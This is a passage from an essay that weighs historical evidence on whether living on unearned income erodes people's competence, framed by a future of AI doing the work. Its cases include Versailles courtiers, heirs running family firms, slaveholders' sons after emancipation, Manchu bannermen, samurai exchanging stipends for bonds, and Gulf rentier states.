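Census records support this second explanation. *The Economic Effects of American Slavery* (Bleakley and Rhode, 2024) compared land on either side of the whole border between free and slave states, from New Jersey to Iowa. In 1860 the slave side had almost 50 per cent fewer people and lower farm values. Its wages were higher, which should have attracted workers if they were free to move. Bleakley and Rhode conclude that free workers disliked living in a slave society and had to be paid extra to do so. Nearly every group of migrants they could identify had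 settled disproportionately on the free side, including people from slave states. Differences in how much farmers produced with the same land, labour and equipment, the study's closest thing to a measure of skill, explained only a small part of the gap in farm values.

The contrast may also have been weaker in the early 1830s, when Tocqueville travelled. Francis, in *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border*, tried to reproduce Bleakley and Rhode's results on rural population for earlier decades and found a statistically significant effect of slavery only from 1840.

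Tocqueville's remarks about inheritance bear more directly on whether idle people can recover. Under primogeniture, the eldest son of a Southern family took the estate, and his younger brothers stayed idle too, though they were much poorer. When the states abolished primogeniture, estates broke up and most of these families had to earn a living. Tocqueville reports that white Southerners then together gave up their contempt for labour, and that poor men could work without shame. He gives no figures, but if he was right, they had been idle largely because their neighbours looked down on work, and they began working once enough of those neighbours needed the money.

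### Versailles and the charity board

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier uses memoirs of leisured people to think about how people might live if AI did all the necessary work. She draws mainly on the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier at Louis XIV's Versailles. He devoted much of his life to disputes over rank, such as which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could keep their ceremonial headgear on in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and infer their loyalties from their clothes.

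Collier is struck by how keenly Saint-Simon observed people at court and how little the things he observed mattered. Courtiers gained land and lucrative posts through the king's favour, so judging people well was a valuable skill. Catherine the Great, whom Collier describes as intellectually voracious and ruthlessly pragmatic, wrote memoirs of a Russian court where gossip was important in much the same way, and she went on to rule the country.

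Saint-Simon despised the king partly for handing the government of France to talented commoners. The dukes may no longer have been able to govern, but a king who wanted obedient ministers also had good reason to choose men who owed him everything. The appointments therefore do not prove that the dukes were incapable.

Collier's modern example is Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), a study of rich women in a city in the American Midwest. Their husbands had jobs, even if only managing the family money, but just one of the women did, and none had grown up expecting to. Most of their time went into voluntary work, which meant sitting on the boards of operas, hospitals and charities and raising money from other rich people. They learned fundraising through the Junior League, an exclusive women's service organisation. About a third did the voluntary work despite disliking it.

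Raising money is a real skill, and some of the women Ostrander interviewed valued the work because it gave them responsibilities for which no employer would have thought them qualified. But they cared little about whether the work achieved anything. One spoke of "that illusion of being useful". Their indifference to results may be a better warning about effortless provision than Saint-Simon's quarrels over hats. A board member who backs a useless programme may never hear that it failed, and so has little chance to correct the mistake, whereas a shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock soon finds out. The interviews cannot show whether these women had become worse at anything. The women also grew up when few people of their class expected a wife to have a career, so it is hard to separate the effects of money from those of being female in the 1950s and 1960s.

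Collier offers a comparison, though she uses it to make a different point. In the late 1950s the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. They had poorly paid, insecure jobs and nobody provided for them. Yet they too spent their free time gossiping within a closed circle, distrusted outsiders and punished anyone who stepped out of line, including boys who did too well at school. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, they failed to organise against it. So the narrow interests and constant gossip that look so much like decay at Versailles also occur among people who have to work for a living. Collier attributes both to societies in which a person's standing depends on belonging to a group.

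Memoirs and a single ethnography can show that intelligent people with every material comfort have sometimes lived like this, but not how many did. Collier warns against judging a society by one disappointed man, and a noble who stayed at home to manage his woods had less reason to write about court intrigue. Nobody tested what Saint-Simon could have done with a failing estate, either.

### Darwin and the fox-hunters

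Some defenders of the leisure class have argued that free time made people more able. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the grandson of an earl, wrote that this class had "contributed nearly the whole of what we call civilization". He credited its members with discovering the sciences, cultivating the arts and writing the books.

Henry Cavendish, a grandson of two dukes, inherited a vast fortune. In the 1790s he worked out the density of the Earth by measuring the tiny pull of heavy lead balls on lighter ones. He never needed the money, and he left so much of his work on electricity unpublished that he can hardly have been seeking fame. Charles Darwin lived on family wealth and spent eight years studying barnacles. Both men practised difficult skills for decades without needing to, so people do not always stop when the need goes.

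It is harder to argue that leisure made them able. Both had been to university when very few people could go. Darwin's father and grandfather were busy doctors, so he did not come from a long line of idle men. Hardly anyone without a private income had time for experiments, so most experimenters would have had one even if few rich men took up science.

Bertrand Russell estimated that for every Darwin, the leisured class produced tens of thousands of landowners who thought of nothing more intelligent than "fox-hunting and punishing poachers". He wanted to share leisure more sensibly by having everyone work four hours a day, and he predicted that at least 1 per cent of people would then use their spare time for something of public importance. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the leisured class produced Darwins at a rate of 0.005 per cent, and Russell's 1 per cent is 200 times that. The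 two figures are not strictly comparable, because people can do important things without being Darwin, but he gave no evidence for the 1 per cent. He did say that people would need much more education to learn to use leisure well. The American cash trial run by OpenResearch gives some support to that caution, since its recipients worked less but did not gain significantly more degrees.

Modern inventors also come disproportionately from rich families. Alex Bell and colleagues, in *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), linked patents to tax records and found that children of the richest 1 per cent of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. Children who grew up around inventors were also more likely to become inventors. In Finland, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that the link with parents' income shrank greatly once they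 accounted for the parents' education and the child's intelligence test score. These studies are about privilege rather than leisure. The very rich today, as Collier notes, mostly work or mix with people who do, so their children can have money and still grow up around working adults.

### Heirs in charge of firms and countries

Family firms allow a more systematic comparison than extreme cases like Darwin and the fox-hunters, because accountants record how a company performs under an heir. In *Inherited Control and Firm Performance* (2006), Pérez-González found that companies whose new chief executive was related to the old one, a founder or a large shareholder were less profitable than companies that promoted somebody unrelated. They also had lower market values relative to their assets. The weak results were concentrated in companies where the relative had not attended a selective college.

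The heirs who had attended selective colleges also grew up in business families, so that upbringing cannot have ruined all the heirs, though Carnegie would have blamed the inheritance for deadening their talents. The colleges either selected the able heirs or taught them something.

It is also possible that relatives take over worse firms. VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management* gives the example of a company in such a bad state that nobody outside the family would run it. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, got round this problem by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. The sex of a first child is random, but Danish owners were more likely to keep the job in the family if theirs was a boy.

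An invented example shows how the method works. Suppose 40 of every 100 firms with a first-born son pass to a relative, against 30 of every 100 with a first-born daughter, and that profitability falls by half a percentage point more, on average, in the first group. The child's sex should affect profits only through the choice of successor, so the ten extra family successions have to account for the whole difference. The effect of each is then

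0.5 ÷ (0.40 − 0.30) = 5 percentage points.

*Inside the Family Firm* reports that, in Danish data, family succession reduced firms' operating profit as a share of assets by at least four percentage points.

This is good evidence that choosing a relative harms a firm, but it doesn't show that wealth had harmed the relative. A family has few candidates. The ablest of *n* people picked at random will, on average, rank *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the way up the population by ability. The abler of two children therefore averages about the 67th percentile, and the best of 100 applicants about the 99th. Heirs would do worse than outsiders even if they had grown up like everyone else. Business researchers call this the small-pool effect.

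*Underperformance in Family Successions* (2025), which examines 2,400 changes of chief executive at Norwegian family firms, considers another explanation, that heirs lack experience of working anywhere else. This would be closer to a real loss of competence through provision. A daughter who joins her father's company straight from school may never have had a boss willing to tell her that her plan was bad. Laziness is a third possibility. Profits alone cannot separate the three, since a gifted heir who does little work and a dull one who works hard might produce equally poor results.

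Japan is an exception. Among companies listed there in the decades after the Second World War, those run by heirs did better than similar ones run by professional managers. Japanese business families have long been willing to adopt a capable adult, often a son-in-law, and make him the heir, which lets them choose from a much larger pool than their own children.

Countries have had the same problem with kings. *History's Masters*, by Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer, studies European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Generations of marriage between cousins had left some rulers less able than others, largely by accident, and states did worse under the less able ones unless a parliament limited their power. The study shows the harm in filling a job by inheritance, but it can't show the effects of comfort because all these monarchs grew up with every comfort.

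Hereditary rule may have an advantage that partly makes up for this. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Timothy Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol studied national leaders from 1874 to 2004 and found that economies grew faster under hereditary leaders where there were few other constraints on the leader. Their explanation is that a ruler who hopes to leave the country to his son has a reason to look after it. Inheritance can therefore make rulers less able while giving them more reason to make an effort.

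### Slaveholders' sons

The American Civil War stripped the South's slaveholding elite of much of its wealth within a few years, so it is possible to see how the children of slaveholders managed without that wealth. Enslaved people accounted for about half of all wealth in the South before the war, and owners received no compensation for emancipation outside the District of Columbia.

*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, published version, 2021) compares white Southern families who had been equally rich in 1860 but had held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. A family that had owned mostly slaves, for instance, lost far more than one that had owned mostly land and a shop. In an interview with the American Economic Association (*The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War*, 2021), Leah Boustan put the extra loss at about 20 per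 cent for families who had owned one or two slaves and at 50 to 70 per cent for the largest slaveholders. Yet by 1900 the sons of the families that lost more had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the comparison families, and by 1940 the grandsons had caught up completely.

The 1900 census did not ask about wealth, so the researchers estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived. A son counts as having recovered if he had the sort of job that well-off men had. This is only a minor drawback for studying competence, since holding a good job is at least loosely connected with being able to do it.

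Ager and colleagues consider several explanations for the recovery in their 2019 working paper. Inherited talent is unlikely to be the main one, because the result holds when they allow for differences between surnames, which should capture much of what runs in families. Business sense does not explain it well either, because slaveholders' sons also caught up in towns, where the comparison families were often merchants and manufacturers who presumably had as much of it. Running a plantation also had not prepared a man for the new system of sharecropping, in which he had to bargain with tenants who could leave.

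The best explanation is that the families knew and married one another. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, particularly men who had lost less than the sons' own fathers. A father-in-law with some capital left could pay for a share in a cotton mill. Edward Copelan, whose family in Georgia had lost its slaves and much of its money, left farming, became a clerk and eventually did very well as a merchant. According to one historian, more than 60 per cent of the owners of North Carolina's new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families.

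Copelan evidently could learn a new trade, which counts against the idea that a childhood among slaves and servants leaves people unable to relearn. The statistics are weaker evidence, because they measure the sons' recovery against other rich white Southerners, many of whom had also grown up with slaves. A weakness common to both groups would not show. In 1900, Southern sons were still behind the sons of equally rich Northerners, by about a quarter of what their own fathers had lost. Ager and colleagues attribute this to the South's weak economy. Most planters had also kept their land, and they used their political influence to get laws against vagrancy and against luring workers away, which made it harder for freed people to seek better terms elsewhere.

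The sons had inherited the skills their class had always practised, such as making a good marriage, raising money from friends and getting favourable laws passed. They could do without most other skills because the people who knew how to grow cotton were still there, now working the land as tenants. Louis XIV could likewise find commoners to run his government while his dukes argued over the etiquette of hats. Elites like these left much useful work to other people, who kept learning how to do it.

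## Hereditary stipends: Manchu bannermen and samurai

The slaveholders' families recovered within a generation or two. Ibn Khaldun, a North African statesman and historian, argued in *The Muqaddimah* (1377) that comfort ruins a ruling family over about four generations. He was describing desert tribes that conquered cities and settled in them. He believed these tribes won because their men were ready to defend one another, a solidarity that his translator Franz Rosenthal calls "group feeling".

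### From the builder to the destroyer

Ibn Khaldun describes the decline of a leading family mainly as a failure to pass on knowledge. In Rosenthal's translation, the founder "knows what it cost him to do the work", and he keeps the qualities that made him successful. His son learns them by watching him, but less well, since people learn less from studying something than from doing it. The grandson imitates what the family has always done. The great-grandson thinks people respect his family because of its birth, and doesn't know that his ancestors earned obedience by being humble towards their followers and considerate of their feelings. He treats the followers with contempt, and they transfer their loyalty to another branch of the family.

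Ibn Khaldun says a whole ruling group lasts three generations of forty years each, or 120 years. The first generation is used to hardship, and its members share the glory. The second lives comfortably under a ruler who keeps the glory for himself, but it knew the first generation and retains some of its virtues. The third has forgotten desert life and depends on others to defend it, so by the fourth the group's prestige is gone.

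Comfort is only part of this explanation. Ibn Khaldun explains in a later chapter that rulers also humiliate and kill the relatives who might challenge them, which would destroy solidarity even in a poor tribe. The court's growing expenses lead to heavier taxes, and as soldiers' allowances rise faster than revenue, the ruler can afford fewer soldiers. Stipends also do damage because soldiers who grow up under an established dynasty come to see their allowance as wages, and few people, he remarks, would hire themselves out to die.

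Ibn Khaldun is less clear about everyday competence. He writes that the city dweller cannot look after his own needs because he is either too weak or too proud. But a man who is too proud to do the work may still be able to do it, like Veblen's impoverished gentlemen.

The theory is hard to refute, because Ibn Khaldun allows that some families last five or six generations and that a decayed dynasty can survive if nobody attacks it. But it does suggest roughly when decline should come and what should go first. On his account, courage and solidarity disappear before skill does. The third generation can still ride and fight well, and looks formidable until someone challenges it.

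### The Eight Banners

The Manchus fit the theory's starting conditions well. They came from the forests of the north-east and prided themselves on mounted archery. In 1615 their leader Nurhaci organised his followers into eight military divisions, each with its own flag. These Eight Banners came to include Mongols and Chinese too. In 1644 their armies entered China proper, where the Manchu Qing dynasty ruled until 1912. Bannermen inherited their status, and the dynasty supported them in return for military service. In 1808 the Jiaqing emperor reminded them that the dynasty had given them homes, fields, silver and rice, so that they could "eat food without having to cultivate it", as Zheng (2025) translates it in *Parties and Scandals*.

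Rhoads (2000), in *Manchus and Han*, reports that a private in the banner light cavalry received 36 taels of silver (a tael was a little over an ounce) and well over a ton of grain a year. Soldiers in the dynasty's main Chinese army earned at most half as much. The state also helped bannermen pay for weddings and funerals, and their widows kept half the stipend. According to Porter's *Zhao Quan Adds a Salary*, banner soldiers did little fighting by about 1800, so in peacetime the job was close to a sinecure.

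In return, banner families gave up a good deal of freedom. About half of them belonged to Beijing and most of the rest to ninety-one provincial garrisons, where they often lived in separate walled quarters. They needed permission to go more than about thirteen miles from the capital, or about half that distance from most provincial garrisons. The law barred every man in the banners, including those without a stipend, from trade and all other work except as a soldier, official or farmer. Few garrison families in the cities still had land to farm, so most of the men could only hope for a post as a soldier or official.

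Bannermen had plenty of time for hobbies. They raised songbirds, collected whistles that they tied to pigeons, and sang Beijing opera. In a novel set in Chengdu at the end of the dynasty, Li Jieren describes men in the Manchu quarter strolling about with bird cages and fishing rods, while everyone in the Chinese city is in a hurry.

### Archery and the Manchu language

The Qing court tested the people it supported, which hardly any modern study of unearned income has done. Emperors regarded the Manchu language and mounted archery as the core of the Manchu way of life. They set up schools, gave bonuses and promotions to men who knew the language well, and had soldiers and officers take an oral examination every five years. Anyone who failed twice in a row risked dismissal.

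Even so, bannermen were using Manchu less by the early eighteenth century. The Jiaqing emperor complained that officials in his own household copied documents letter by letter without recognising the letters. Rhoads reports that by the end of the nineteenth century only about 1 per cent of Manchus in Hulan, a district in the far north-east, could read Manchu, and no more than 0.2 per cent could speak it.

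This is a real loss of skill, but the bannermen's limited need for Manchu in daily life seems to explain it better than the comfort of a stipend. Most bannermen lived among far more Chinese speakers and needed Chinese every day. The Xibe, a people of Mongol origin, were bannermen too, but many of them lived in the remote Yili valley near the Russian border. They learned Manchu so well that it replaced Mongolian as their own language.

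Stuart Russell's worry about AI is that the rewards for learning will decay once learning is no longer useful. In China, the court's rewards for learning Manchu lasted well over two centuries, but most people stopped learning the language anyway. The tests did preserve a minimum, since soldiers apparently learned enough to pass. When the court formed a partly modern banner force in the 1860s, its officers could still give orders in Manchu and expect the men to understand them.

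Mounted archery declined for a simpler reason, which was lack of practice. One elite unit in Beijing practised archery on foot six times a month but from horseback only twice a year. That is too little to shoot well from a galloping horse, however hard a soldier's life is. The emperors gave up their great hunting expeditions in 1821. By then the bow was becoming obsolete, and the court was partly responsible for the bannermen's failure to give it up. In 1820 the Jiaqing emperor told soldiers in the north-east to hunt with bows instead of muskets.

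The bannermen's decline fits Ibn Khaldun's timing fairly well. The conquest of Xinjiang in the 1750s, a little over a century after the Manchus entered China, was the last campaign in which bannermen did most of the fighting. They were ineffective against a large rebellion in the 1790s, and the dynasty came to depend on Chinese armies and local militias, much as Ibn Khaldun said an ageing dynasty would. But the dynasty lasted for more than a century after that.

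His order of events does not fit the banner troops at Zhenjiang and Nanjing, who kept their courage and solidarity long after their archery had decayed. When a British force attacked Zhenjiang in 1842, nearly 200 years after the conquest, the banner troops kept fighting even after the British had scaled the walls. The historian Peter Ward Fay, whom Rhoads quotes, says that they would neither surrender nor run. In 1853 the Nanjing garrison held out for thirteen days against the Taiping rebels, who killed more than 30,000 people when they broke in. The defenders may have had little to gain by surrendering, since the rebels had sworn to slaughter the Manchus.

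### Lalin and Shuangcheng

The best-known attempt to make bannermen support themselves failed. By the 1730s the banner population had outgrown the number of paid posts, and officials were looking for ways to save money. In 1742 the Qianlong emperor ordered Beijing bannermen to resettle at Lalin, in the Manchurian homeland. According to Chen's *State-Sponsored Inequality*, the government settled 3,000 households there between 1742 and 1758 and gave each the same amount of land, but many soon abandoned it and returned to Beijing.

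Chen explains that these families had lived in the capital for a century and could not adapt to the countryside. Chen's account doesn't show whether they were unable to learn to farm or learned enough to see that life in Beijing was better. The bannermen of the early seventeenth century had farmed in peacetime, which suggests that the later families had lost competence. But there was no comparison group of other Beijing families, such as carpenters, moved to Lalin. They might have gone home too, since they would also have had to start their first farm on a cold frontier, far from their relatives.

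The government tried again in the nineteenth century, with more preparation, at Shuangcheng, just north-west of Lalin. Between 1815 and 1820 it moved in 3,000 households of bannermen from other parts of Manchuria. The first fifty-three households from Beijing set out in 1824 on a journey of about six weeks, after officials had promised them good land, clean houses and help with the farming. Over two decades, 698 households arrived from Beijing and a second northern city, and each received twice as much land as the rural bannermen.

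The Beijing families' larger entitlements lasted until 1906, and Chen finds that the social hierarchy survived the fall of the dynasty. Some families lost their land, but the group as a whole turned its privileges into lasting wealth and status.

These settlers had more land and much more help than the Lalin settlers, so we can't conclude that they had recovered the skills the Lalin settlers lacked. Chinese migrants and unregistered bannermen kept arriving, despite a ban, to work as tenants and labourers, so a man from Beijing could keep a farm going without being good at ploughing. He did need a landlord's skills to choose tenants, collect rent and hold on to his property. As in the American South after the Civil War, an elite kept its position partly because people who knew how to farm lived nearby.

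Rural bannermen are better evidence that banner status did not make people helpless. In Daoyi, a banner village in southern Manchuria, only about 4 per cent of the men were soldiers in the late eighteenth century, and most of the others farmed. In a village further north, soldiers' families added to their pay by trapping river fish. Rhoads judges that such families were less badly off than those in the cities, although urban soldiers had more prestige.

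### Comfort or the ban on other work

Many bannermen never lived comfortably enough to show how comfort affects competence. The dynasty fixed their pay at the start and did not raise it with prices, according to Zheng, and in the late nineteenth century it cut stipends by 30 to 40 per cent. The number of posts hardly grew as the population increased. Rhoads estimates that by the late nineteenth century only about one bannerman in ten drew a soldier's pay, though company rolls from 1904 suggest that roughly half of those in Beijing did. The rest relied on relatives, debts and odd jobs. An idle bannerman who found seasonal work in the palace might earn one or two taels a year.

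The novelist Lao She grew up in such a household in Beijing. His father was a palace guard paid three taels a month. The family had long ago sold nearly all its land, apart from a small plot with some gravestones on it. Their income was secure but didn't reliably meet their needs. They bought everything on credit, and paying their debts when the stipend came left them so short of cash that they had to borrow again.

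The people who complained about decadence were also not neutral observers. In 1838 officials caught several princes and senior bannermen at a party with opium and prostitutes in a Buddhist convent outside Beijing. The court took the scandal as a sign of general decay among bannermen. Zheng compares this reaction with other bannermen's stories and ballads about the affair, which mocked the culprits as rich men out of touch with everyone else. A prince of the highest rank received 10,000 taels a year, nearly 280 times a cavalryman's pay. Foreign travellers and Chinese revolutionaries also called the Manchus lazy. But the revolutionaries wanted to overthrow them, and a traveller who saw a man idling in the street could not tell whether he was allowed to do anything else.

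Wealth did not always make bannermen incapable. The Wanggiya clan spent its money on training its sons, hiring eminent scholars to teach them and building them a large library. Its members passed the imperial examinations and reached high office in nearly every generation. This training kept the clan successful far beyond the point at which Ibn Khaldun expected a family to collapse. Bannermen had easier routes into office than other people, so the clan's high posts are weaker evidence of ability than its examination results.

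The ban on other work probably explains more of the idleness in the garrison cities than comfort does. Unpaid bannermen there had little comfort, but they could not legally open a shop or learn a trade. Rural bannermen could farm, and most supported themselves that way. The comparison is imperfect because the city families also had more stipends to live on.

The stipend and the ban also reinforced each other. A family that left the banners would have given up its chance of a salary, lighter punishments and easier entry into government. In 1865 an edict allowed bannermen to leave and make their own living, but the government never carried it out, and Rhoads finds no evidence that many people asked to go. An 1898 edict lifting the ban on other work had as little effect. Historians therefore cannot tell what large numbers of city bannermen would have done if they had been free to work and still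 had a stipend.

Two senior Chinese officials, Zhang Zhidong and Liu Kunyi, proposed a more practical plan in 1901. As Rhoads describes it, bannermen would have gone to schools that taught trades or military skills, and would have kept their stipends until they could earn a living. The officials thought this would solve most of the problem in five or ten years, so they evidently did not believe that bannermen had lost the ability to learn. But the plan could have discouraged bannermen from learning a trade well, since a man who became a good carpenter would have lost his stipend. Modern welfare systems have the same flaw.

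Under such a system, a man could put great patience and some ingenuity into getting a stipend, as a court case from the southern city of Guangzhou shows. From the 1750s the dynasty expelled many Chinese families from the provincial banners, including Zhao Quan's. Porter writes that in 1793 Zhao arranged for a Manchu soldier to secretly adopt his newborn son, so that the boy could one day draw a salary for both fathers to share. Zhao had named him Tianlu, which means "to add an official salary". Twenty years later the son got a post in the cavalry, but the adoptive father refused to share the money. Zhao then told the son the truth, and the son went straight to his commander and confessed. Zhao died in custody. How he supported himself in the meantime is unknown, so the case is little evidence of how well expelled bannermen coped.

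### Samurai with bonds instead of stipends

Japan ended its warriors' stipends and opened other occupations to them. The samurai had been the ruling military class from 1603 to 1867, a mostly peaceful period about as long as Qing rule in China. They and their families made up about 5 per cent of the population, and in the 1870s their hereditary stipends accounted for between a quarter and a third of government spending. In 1876 the new Meiji government forced the samurai to exchange their stipends for bonds.

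Basco and Tang, in *The Samurai Bond*, put the loss at up to 75 per cent of a samurai's previous income. It varied so much because the government gave people with small stipends a bond worth more years of their stipend, at a higher rate of interest. At the two ends of the scale, the yearly interest as a share of the old stipend was

smallest stipends: 14 years' stipend × 7 per cent = 98 per cent

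largest stipends: 5 years' stipend × 5 per cent = 25 per cent.

The poorest samurai therefore kept nearly all their income at first, though many had already been struggling on it. High inflation over the next few years reduced what the interest could buy. The government had introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's monopoly on military service, and in 1876 it forbade them to carry swords. Some rioted, and a large rebellion in 1877 failed.

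Japanese speakers still use the phrase "samurai business methods" for an amateurish venture that is sure to fail. The typical example is a former warrior who opens a shop but is too proud to bow to his customers. Many such ventures must have failed, and some historians have accused the samurai of incompetence as investors and managers. But the phrase doesn't show whether their shops failed more often than other new shops in the same years. Someone who first goes into trade at forty is likely to make mistakes, even if he has worked hard at something else all his life.

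Samurai did much better in work that resembled what they had done before. During the long peace, many had become administrators for their lords, and their schools taught them to read, write and keep records. Samurai of middling and low rank led the new government, and many others became officials, policemen and teachers. They had kept practising these skills while receiving stipends because their lords gave them work. Connections also helped, since the men making the appointments were often samurai themselves.

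The government allowed people to use the new bonds as capital for national banks, and the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. By 1879 samurai and nobles had supplied 76 per cent of the capital, compared with less than 15 per cent from merchants. The economic historian Kozo Yamamura doubted that this made the samurai the founders of modern Japanese banking. When he included private banks and smaller lenders, he found that commoners had played the more important part, as Basco and Tang report. Only 27 per cent of the bonds by value went into the national banks.

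A former samurai who exchanged his bond for bank shares may have made a sensible decision, but he did not need to know how to assess a loan. Basco and Tang find that in regions that had received more bonds per person and had early railways, service industries grew faster and farming grew more slowly. They attribute this to the supply of credit, which could have had the same effect even if the samurai had no business skill. Samurai did start many companies of their own between 1876 and 1889, some of them large, and this is better evidence of initiative.

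The samurai lived on hereditary stipends for more than two and a half centuries and still produced people who could run a modern state. How the typical samurai fared is less clear, because successful ministers and bankers left more records than men who sold their swords and fell into poverty. The contrast with China has causes besides the ban on work. Samurai were ethnically Japanese, and some had led the revolution that created the new government, whereas the Chinese revolutionaries of 1911 regarded the Manchus as foreign oppressors.

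### Sparta, Cairo and Istanbul

Some other ruling groups were also provided for, but the state controlled what they practised. Spartan citizens lived on food grown by helots, a subject people tied to the land, and took no part in trade. The state trained boys in groups from the age of seven, and men were liable for military service until sixty. While this system lasted, living on other people's labour did not make Spartans bad soldiers. Their infantry had the highest reputation in Greece until the Thebans beat it at Leuctra in 371 BC. By then Sparta had very few full citizens left, partly because men who could not contribute their share of the communal meals lost their citizenship. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that Spartans had excelled only while other Greeks did not train, and that they had never learned how to live at peace.

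The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517, tried to prevent decline by recruiting outsiders. They bought boys as slaves, mostly from the steppes north of the Black Sea and later from the Caucasus, trained them as cavalrymen and then freed them. The best rose to command armies and live on the revenue from large estates. Their sons, who were born free and rich, generally could not join the corps, though sultans' sons often took the throne. Ibn Khaldun, a judge in Cairo under the Mamluks, thought newly bought soldiers keener and hardier than the children of earlier ones. The regime lasted more than twice the 120 years he expected a dynasty to last. The recruits' hard childhoods may have helped, but the buyers also picked promising boys and trained them for years. Some of the excluded sons learned difficult things despite growing up rich. Ibn Taghribirdi, the son of a leading commander,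 became one of the great historians of Egypt.

Until the late sixteenth century, an Ottoman prince usually governed a province, with his own court and advisers, before competing with his brothers for the throne. The winner often had the others killed. Later sultans kept the princes inside the palace in Istanbul, where servants met their needs and they had almost no chance to practise governing. Süleyman II had been confined for about forty years when officials came to make him sultan in 1687, and he is said to have thought they had come to kill him. Decades of fear and isolation may have harmed him as much as lack of practice did, so his case cannot isolate the effect of having his needs met. The empire also still had experienced administrators. Two years into his reign, Süleyman appointed one of them, Köprülü Fazıl Mustafa Pasha, as grand vizier, and he reorganised the army and recaptured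 Belgrade in 1690.

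## Oil-funded citizens and the rentier mentality

Bannermen and samurai were minorities whose stipends came from other people's taxes. Since the oil boom of the 1970s, a few Gulf monarchies have been able to support most of their citizens while hardly taxing anyone. Political scientists call such countries rentier states.

The economist Hossein Mahdavy set out the idea of the rentier state in a 1970 essay on Iran. As Smith and Waldner explain in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he defined such a state by the size of the payments it receives directly from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Oil was especially important because producing it had little connection with the rest of the economy. Mahdavy wrote mostly about Iranian industry but ended by observing that a government with no need to tax its citizens is more independent of them.

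In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani described a "rentier mentality" among the citizens of rentier states, a "break in the work-reward causation" in which people get income through chance or situation instead of work and risk. *Introduction and Overview* (2025), a book chapter on the concept, argues that this mentality is not specifically Arab or Muslim, because nobody in the Gulf could have survived without hard work before oil, and people anywhere might work less hard if they had a large unearned income.

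Oil money could also make citizens less capable by leading the state to neglect their education. A government funded by income tax gains when its citizens become skilled and earn more, but one funded by oil loses little if they leave school unable to do fractions. Some writers on AI call a similar danger the "intelligence curse". Such neglect would harm even eager pupils, so it is a separate problem from a rentier mentality, which could lead to poor results even in excellent schools.

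A Kuwaiti graduate who takes an undemanding state job because it pays more than a demanding private one understands the link between effort and reward. This ordinary choice is easily mistaken for a rentier mentality.

### Public jobs, foreign workers and cheap fuel

Gulf governments distribute most of their shared oil money through public jobs. In *The political economy of reforms under Vision 2030*, Hertog, a political scientist who specialises in the region, argues that Saudi Arabia should not be called a welfare state. In 2019 the Saudi government spent 77 billion riyals on social benefits and 504 billion, nearly half its budget, on public employees' pay. The policy began as a defence against revolution. Arab nationalists and other left-wing movements seemed to threaten the monarchy in the late 1950s and 1960s, and Prince Faisal's 1962 programme adopted many of their economic demands.

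Nobody outside the Saudi government knows exactly how many citizens it employs, because the published statistics leave out much of the security sector. Hertog estimates the number by dividing the wage bill by the average public salary of 11,600 riyals a month:

504 billion ÷ (11,600 × 12) ≈ 3.6 million.

About 1.7 million Saudis worked in private firms, so on this estimate the state employed roughly two-thirds of working citizens. *Not All Jobs Are Created Equal*, Khan's summary of a 2022 seminar, gives a similar figure of 66 per cent for Saudi Arabia, and 90 per cent for the United Arab Emirates. In *Oil slump prompts Gulf states to take shine off cushy government jobs*, Reuters cited International Monetary Fund figures from around 2016 that put the share above 75 per cent in Kuwait and Qatar, at about 50 per cent in Oman and at 35 per cent in Bahrain.

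Foreigners do most of the work in private Gulf companies, often for very low wages. In Oman, citizens held only 12.5 per cent of private-sector jobs in 2019, according to Ennis's *Millennial Dreams in Oil Economies*. Migrant labour makes services cheap, so Gulf citizens have other people doing tasks for them as well as receiving money. Some neglect also comes from firms rather than the state. Employers can hire foreigners who already have some experience, and Hertog notes that these firms have traditionally invested little in training local people.

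Citizens also get free education and healthcare, help with housing, and cheap fuel and electricity, whatever job they have. The public salary depends on holding a public job, so it discourages private work more than most ways of sharing oil money. Saudis in private firms earn 7,300 riyals on average, and the average public salary is 4,300 higher. Suppose that the extra 4,300 is the employee's share of the oil money and the rest is payment for work. A clerk who leaves for an average private job loses the 4,300. If the state paid that sum to every citizen as a grant, she would keep it wherever she worked. *Making wealth sharing more efficient in high-rent countries*, also by Hertog, proposes unconditional grants of this kind, like a larger Alaska dividend, along with cuts to public employment and energy subsidies.

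### Half of Kuwait's state employees

According to Reuters, the Kuwaiti government reported in 2011 that half of its employees had been absent from January to March, at a cost of more than 10.5 million dinars ($35 million).

The cost is too small for half the workforce to have been away for three months. Kuwait had around 400,000 civil servants a few years later. If 200,000 people were absent, the cost comes to about $175 each, probably no more than a few days' pay in such a rich country. More likely, half the employees missed some work during the quarter.

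A later count also makes absence look less dramatic. Geoffrey Martin, a political scientist who has worked in Kuwait, cites a newspaper report of 1,084,000 days of sickness or absence in the government sector in the first half of 2014. Spread over 400,000 people, that is 2.7 days each in six months, which would be unremarkable in a European civil service. The count may be too low if nobody records the people who sign in and go home.

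Having too little to do in the office may be a bigger problem than absence. Martin watched one office manager work 40 minutes a day while pretending to work for 13 hours. Ahmed, a 26-year-old Qatari, told Reuters that on his first day at the transport ministry he saw colleagues without clear duties carrying documents between offices, and others asleep or watching television. The tricks he learned included leaving a jacket on his chair and scheduling emails for the afternoon. A colleague advised him to befriend the Nepali waiters who brought the tea, because they knew when the boss had left.

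These jobs involve little or no work, and people who trained for something else could lose their skills in them. Some Kuwaitis told Martin that the state assigns people to whatever posts are available rather than to ones they are qualified for, which would make such losses common. But absence rates and office anecdotes are evidence only of how hard people work, not of whether they have lost skills.

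### Asking Gulf citizens about work

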